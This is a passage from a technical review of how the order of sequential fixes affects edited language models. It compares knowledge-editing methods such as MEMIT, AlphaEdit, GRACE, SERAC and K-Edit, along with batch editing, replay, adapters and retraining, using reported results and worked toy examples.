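For AlphaEdit, the best order raised the scores on the two knowledge domains by 25 and 38 points but hardly changed the others. Since every score comes from the end of the sequence, a domain can gain just by moving to a later position. Changing the method had a larger effect on ZsRE than changing the order. Even in the default order, Mu-Edit scored 27 points higher than AlphaEdit did in the best order. Besides choosing what to protect, Mu-Edit drops the weakest protected directions when two domains conflict strongly, which constrains later edits less.

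This test compares the best order with only one other. A second test, with seven domains, included 50 random orders, all using Mu-Edit. On ZsRE, the best order scored 0.883. Liang and colleagues describe 0.787 to 0.882 as a 95% confidence interval for the random orders' mean score.

That description is hard to reconcile with the numbers. For the mean of 50 orders to have an interval this wide, the individual scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.17. The upper end of the interval also equals the best order's score on three of the seven domains. The interval may instead show the range of scores from individual random orders, which would mean the best order matched or slightly exceeded the top of that range on every domain. If the description is correct, the test gives only weak evidence about how the best order compares with a typical random one.

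### When the next edit is not known in advance

Liang and colleagues also propose a "greedy order" for domains that arrive one at a time. It keeps a list of past domains and inserts each new one where it conflicts least with its immediate neighbours. The developer applies the new edit to the current model without undoing or repeating earlier edits, and protects the two domains that precede the new one in the list.

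Suppose she has edited facts, then safety, then sentiment, and now has to edit Chinese knowledge. If the list places it straight after safety, the update protects facts and safety but not sentiment, even though sentiment was the most recent edit. The edits are still made in the order they arrived. The method only determines which earlier edits to protect, so it doesn't test whether making the same edits in a different order would help.

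The greedy order scored inside the interval for random orders on all seven domains, including ZsRE, where it scored 0.871. If the intervals show the range of individual orders, the greedy order's scores were in roughly the top fifth of that range. If they are confidence intervals for the mean, the test does not show that the greedy order beat the average random order.

The greedy method is much faster than searching for the best order. With ten domains, computing the conflicts took 323 minutes for either method. The greedy method then took 23 seconds, while finding the best order took another 5,503 minutes, or nearly four days, because the program checked all 3,628,800 possible orders. Much of that time was avoidable, since a standard shortest-route algorithm can find the same best order in roughly 100,000 steps.

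### What the rules need and what they gain

The rules ask for different information, and their tests used different measures of success, so the gains in this table are not directly comparable.

| Rule | Information needed | Main cost | Result against random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar neighbours | Data from every task | One training run per task | Significantly less forgetting in one of Bell and Lawrence's four curvature tests; higher average accuracy in Li and Hiratani's image tests |
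| Typical tasks last | Data from every task | One training run per task | Higher average accuracy on three image collections |
| Largest residual | Current loss on each remaining task | A small test before each choice | Better on synthetic and photograph tasks, but can fail badly |
| Easy to hard | A difficulty score for every sample | Scoring and sorting the text | Steadier training in small models, with little difference by 410 million weights |
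| Lie-bracket planner | Data from every source and a target | One gradient and one curvature product per source | Better than about 99% of orders after one step on each source, and 86 to 99.8% after five |
| Lowest conflict between edits | Reference inputs from every domain | About three hours for five domains | At or just above the top of the interval for random orders |

A developer can also try several random orders and keep the best. If she tries nine, the best will on average beat 90% of all random orders. The planner did about this well in two of its three tests with five steps on each source, and better in the third. It doesn't need nine training runs to do this, but it isn't guaranteed to do as well in a long training run. Trying several orders works for runs of any length, provided that she can carry out all the runs and has a test for the behaviour she cares about.

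Both approaches require her to have several fixes ready at once. When failures arrive one at a time and each needs an urgent repair, she has no order to choose. She could still delay the less urgent fixes and order them as a group. The largest-residual rule is probably the easiest to try on such a group, since she only has to test the current model on the remaining failures.

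## Can the order be made not to matter?

A developer who can't choose a good order can try to make every order lead to the same model. She can compute all the fixes together, return to earlier fixes after each new one, store the fixes separately, or train a new model with every correction included. Each approach can reduce the difference that order makes, and some remove it. They require old data, extra computing, or a rule for fixes that contradict each other. In at least one experiment, ignoring the order also made the result worse.

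### Solving for all the edits at once

Batch editing installs many facts with a single weight change. MEMIT, for example, looks for the change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − W₀K₀‖².

Here W₀ is the original weight matrix, K and V hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and K₀ holds the keys of facts the model should keep. The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to the old ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The solution is

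Δ = λ₁(Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ)(λ₁Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ is the change that fact i needs in the original output. The facts enter only through two sums, and a sum is the same in any order, so the order gap is zero.

In the example with two weights, fix A requires x = 1 and fix B requires x + y = 0. With K₀K₀ᵀ set to the identity matrix, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01, the joint solution is (0.98, −0.97), very close to the point (1, −1) that satisfies both fixes. Adding two separately computed changes also gave a result that didn't depend on order, but that result didn't satisfy B. The joint solution avoids this problem because it accounts for the overlap between the keys.

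Order can still affect the result if the editor computes the targets one after another, as EAMET does. A joint solution also doesn't resolve every conflict. Duan and colleagues found that facts about the same subject interfered with each other even when installed together.

### Are bigger batches better?

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that a very large batch could do more harm than several smaller ones. They made 4,096 edits to one layer of Llama 3, varying the batch size from 1 to 4,096. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall score and a single batch of 4,096 gave the worst, although the single batch disturbed neighbouring facts less. They concluded that large-scale editing should use a sequence of batches.

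The comparison may have favoured batches of 1,024, because Yoon and colleagues tuned the strength of the preservation term at that size. Making the term ten times stronger at that batch size cut the share of successful edits from 97.7% to 43.6%.

A later test of Llama 3 suggested the opposite. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrected answers that the model had got wrong, then tested it by letting it write its own answers. MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch and became sharply worse as the batches shrank, while a form of fine-tuning did best with one fact at a time. They suggest that fine-tuning lowers the total loss of a batch and can sacrifice individual facts, whereas MEMIT works out the change for each fact before combining them. Neither method reached 30% accuracy on 1,000 edits. The largest batch held 1,000 facts, about the size that had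 worked best in 2024, so the test doesn't show what happens with bigger batches.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), batch editing of Llama 3 still worked with 10,000 edits, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. The poor result for 4,096 edits in 2024 was therefore not an unavoidable effect of batch size. Still, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), existing methods generally scored lower as joint batches grew from 500 to 10,000 edits. The larger batches also contained more facts, so this decline is not evidence that making the edits in sequence works better.

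### The same result, one edit at a time

When edits arrive one by one, a developer could store every key and target and recompute the whole batch after each new edit. The store would keep growing. Liu and colleagues derived a rule that gives the batch result without it. In compact form, the rule is

W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀG⁻¹,

where W is the current matrix and k and v are the new fact's key and target. G is the matrix that the joint solution inverts, λ₁Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ, with the new key included. The editor adds λ₁kkᵀ to G for each edit, so G stays the same size however many edits there are.

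If fix A comes first, the rule moves the two weights to (0.99, 0). Because G now contains A's key, fix B then lowers y by 0.97 but x by only 0.01, and the weights end at (0.98, −0.97). If B comes first, the weights don't move because B already holds, but its key is still added to G. Fix A then changes both weights together and reaches the same point.

The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps a copy of the original model, because each key and target has to come from it and not from the edited model. The rule matches batch editing exactly for one layer, or for several layers with independent objectives. If changes in a lower layer alter the keys in higher ones, the results can differ. Rounding errors can also build up over a long sequence of edits.

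Liu and colleagues tested the rule with 10,000 single edits from CounterFact. The table shows the percentages for MEMIT with this rule on Qwen3-8B.

| Edits | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The model kept working and lost little general knowledge. But it scored very low from the start on keeping its original answers to unrelated prompts, so the edits were not local even with the effect of order removed.

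Liu and colleagues prove that the rule also keeps the weight matrix's norm below a fixed limit, as long as keys and required changes stay bounded. For editors that ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits, and for those that only protect earlier keys, it rises with the logarithm of that number. Norm anchoring also controls growth, but it does not make the edits independent of order.

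### Going back over earlier fixes

Ordinary training has no such formula, but a developer can approach a joint solution by repeating the fixes. In the two-weight example, each round of projections halves the difference between the results of the two orders.

| Rounds | A then B ends at | B then A ends at | Gap in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.75) | (1, −0.5) | 0.25 |
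| 3 | (0.875, −0.875) | (1, −0.75) | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0.999, −0.999) | (1, −0.998) | 0.001 |

Repetition works here because the fixes are compatible. In the one-weight example, where the fixes pull towards 1 and −1, repeating them to convergence doesn't help, because every round ends at the last fix's target. Alternating single steps on each fix does help. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rounds settle at −0.05 or +0.05, depending on the order. Both are close to 0, the best compromise between the two losses. A learning rate of 0.01 brings them ten times closer.

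Another option is replay, in which the developer mixes stored examples of earlier fixes into the training for each new one. If she replays all of them and trains for long enough, the last round is effectively the same as training on all the fixes together. Replaying a small sample takes less compute but protects only the behaviour that the sample represents.

Both methods need the data from earlier fixes, which privacy rules may forbid the developer to keep. Replay is especially awkward for unlearning, because she would have to store the data she had promised to erase. Distillation between stages avoids some of this problem by using saved copies of the model as teachers.

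Even complete replay may not make two large networks identical, because many weight settings fit the same data. For example, Mutlu's digit networks still differed internally after joint training made them almost equally accurate.

### Separate adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the main model stays unchanged or nearly unchanged. If she trains every adapter on the same original model and uses only one for each input, the order of the fixes can't matter, because no fix starts from weights that another fix has changed.

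In *Synergy over Discrepancy*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on question answering in one stage and summarisation in another, with separate adapters.

| Schedule | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| Summaries first | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Alternating, one pass at a time | 70.3 | 40.7 |

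All three schedules came within 0.2 points of one another. Ye and colleagues conclude that order has a negligible effect because later stages can't overwrite earlier adapters. In another test, they froze the existing adapters and added legal questions as a new stage. The average score on the original four domains fell from 65.5 to 65.4.

The separation was not complete, however. Ye and colleagues describe merging each finished adapter into the main model, so the next stage starts from a changed model. The two tasks may also not conflict much in the first place. Without a test of the same schedules on shared weights, it isn't clear how much of the stability came from the adapters. The comparison also has only two stages and no error bars.

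Separate adapters require a way to choose which one to use. Merging them avoids the choice but can bring interference back. *WISE* (2024) tested merging on 100 edits, saving one trained copy of a layer for each 50 edits and then combining the two copies. The order of the copies doesn't affect a plain average. But merging methods that ignored conflicts between the directions of the changes did much worse than those that resolved them.

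### External memories

Some editing methods leave the model's weights alone and store the fixes separately. GRACE keeps a codebook of keys and values. *LOKI* (2026) explains that when an input's activations fall within a learned radius of a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. SERAC keeps the edits themselves in memory. A classifier identifies questions that concern a stored edit and sends them to a second, smaller model.

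*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such editors on facts from 25 fields. The table shows the scores for single edits to Llama 3.1. On related and unrelated questions, an answer usually counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely predictions, which helps explain why the unedited model does fairly well on related ones.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
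|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

GRACE and SERAC were also the most stable over long sequences, and GRACE's scores hardly changed. ROME declined the most. But GRACE's score on related questions was almost the same as the unedited model's, so the model had learned little beyond the edited prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that distances between activations reflect similarity of meaning. *WISE* reports that no initial radius let GRACE apply edits to rephrased questions without also changing the answers to unrelated ones.

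An editing method can seem stable over a long sequence because few of its edits work in the first place. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits to Llama 3, GRACE had left every unrelated answer unchanged, but the model correctly answered only 2.2% of the edited questions in realistic conditions. The figure was just 1.8% with single edits, so there was little accuracy for a long sequence to reduce.

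SERAC handles related questions much better, but it needs training data for its classifier and second model, and it changes more unrelated answers. External memories can also slow a system down and make it harder to use with existing software, which *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason to prefer editing the weights.

### Contradictory fixes

Even when fixes are stored separately, their order can still matter. *MEMOIR* (2025) notes that each GRACE edit adds, expands or splits an entry in the codebook, so the result can depend on which entries are already there. Suppose keys lie on a line and an entry expands just far enough to cover a new key with the same answer. If the key at 0 is added before the key at 3, the entry is centred on 0 and covers −3 to 3. In the reverse order, it is centred on 3 and covers 0 to 6. An input at 5 gets the stored answer only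 in the reverse order.

A more basic problem arises when two fixes give different answers to the same question. A joint solution weights them equally, so if they share a key, its target is the average of their two values, which may produce neither answer. *WilKE* (2024) instead gives the later edit priority. This deliberately makes order matter again, since a footballer's new club, for example, should replace the previous one.

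With ordinary editors, traces of the old answer can remain after a new edit. *OneEdit* (2024) therefore removes the earlier edit before installing its replacement, so the model holds at most one edit for each fact. If the developer also records when each fact became true, she can keep the edit with the most recent date, and the order in which she makes the fixes will not change the result.

Dates don't resolve every conflict between edits. *WilKE* gives an example in which a first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and a second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German. The second edit might also change the answer about *Hamlet*, even though they concern different subjects. A rule that checks only for repeated questions would miss this conflict.

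### Training again from the start

The most thorough approach is to put every correction into the training data and train a new model, so that no fix starts from weights that an earlier fix has changed. The developer still has to remove or correct old material that contradicts the fixes, and the order of the training stages and examples can still affect the result. Retraining may also lose good properties of the old model, as Tanno and colleagues warned.

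Liu and colleagues describe full retraining as often prohibitively expensive. Developers can use less compute by going back only to the pretrained model and repeating the later training with all the fixes mixed together. The training still adds up if they restart after every fix. With 100 fixes of equal size, the first restart covers one fix, the second covers two, and the last covers all 100, for a total of 5,050 fixes' worth of training, compared with 100 if each fix were trained once. Restarting after every ten fixes reduces the total to 550, but some failures then stay unfixed until the next restart.

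### When a later fix needs an earlier one

Unlike K-Edit, these methods all assume that a fix means the same thing whichever fixes come before it. Markowitz and colleagues designed K-Edit to help edited models draw the right conclusions from new facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also correctly name the prime minister's spouse.

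K-Edit installs the main edits first. It then looks up related facts in a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) and installs those as a second batch. One related edit makes the model complete the prompt "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with Akshata Murty, Sunak's wife. The prompt doesn't mention Sunak, so the model has to rely on the main edit.

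Markowitz and colleagues compared this with computing both sets of edits at the same time, using GPT-J and 3,000 questions that require several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The standard errors for the two K-Edit versions are about 0.6 points.

| Method | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, main edits only | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| K-Edit, all edits computed together | 12.6 | 12.7 |
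| K-Edit, related edits second | 14.5 | 17.0 |

Installing the related edits second was better on both measures. The difference is only about twice its standard error for direct answers, but nearly five times as large for step-by-step reasoning. Markowitz and colleagues suspect that when the editor computes everything together, "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" still refers to Johnson, so the related edit may change the model's information about Johnson's spouse. They did not test installing the related edits first, which would have shown the full order gap.

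The batch-equivalent rule would probably have the same problem, because it takes every key and target from the original model, where Johnson is still prime minister. For dependent facts like these, a developer can install all the main edits in one batch and the edits that depend on them in the next. The order within each batch can still be arbitrary.
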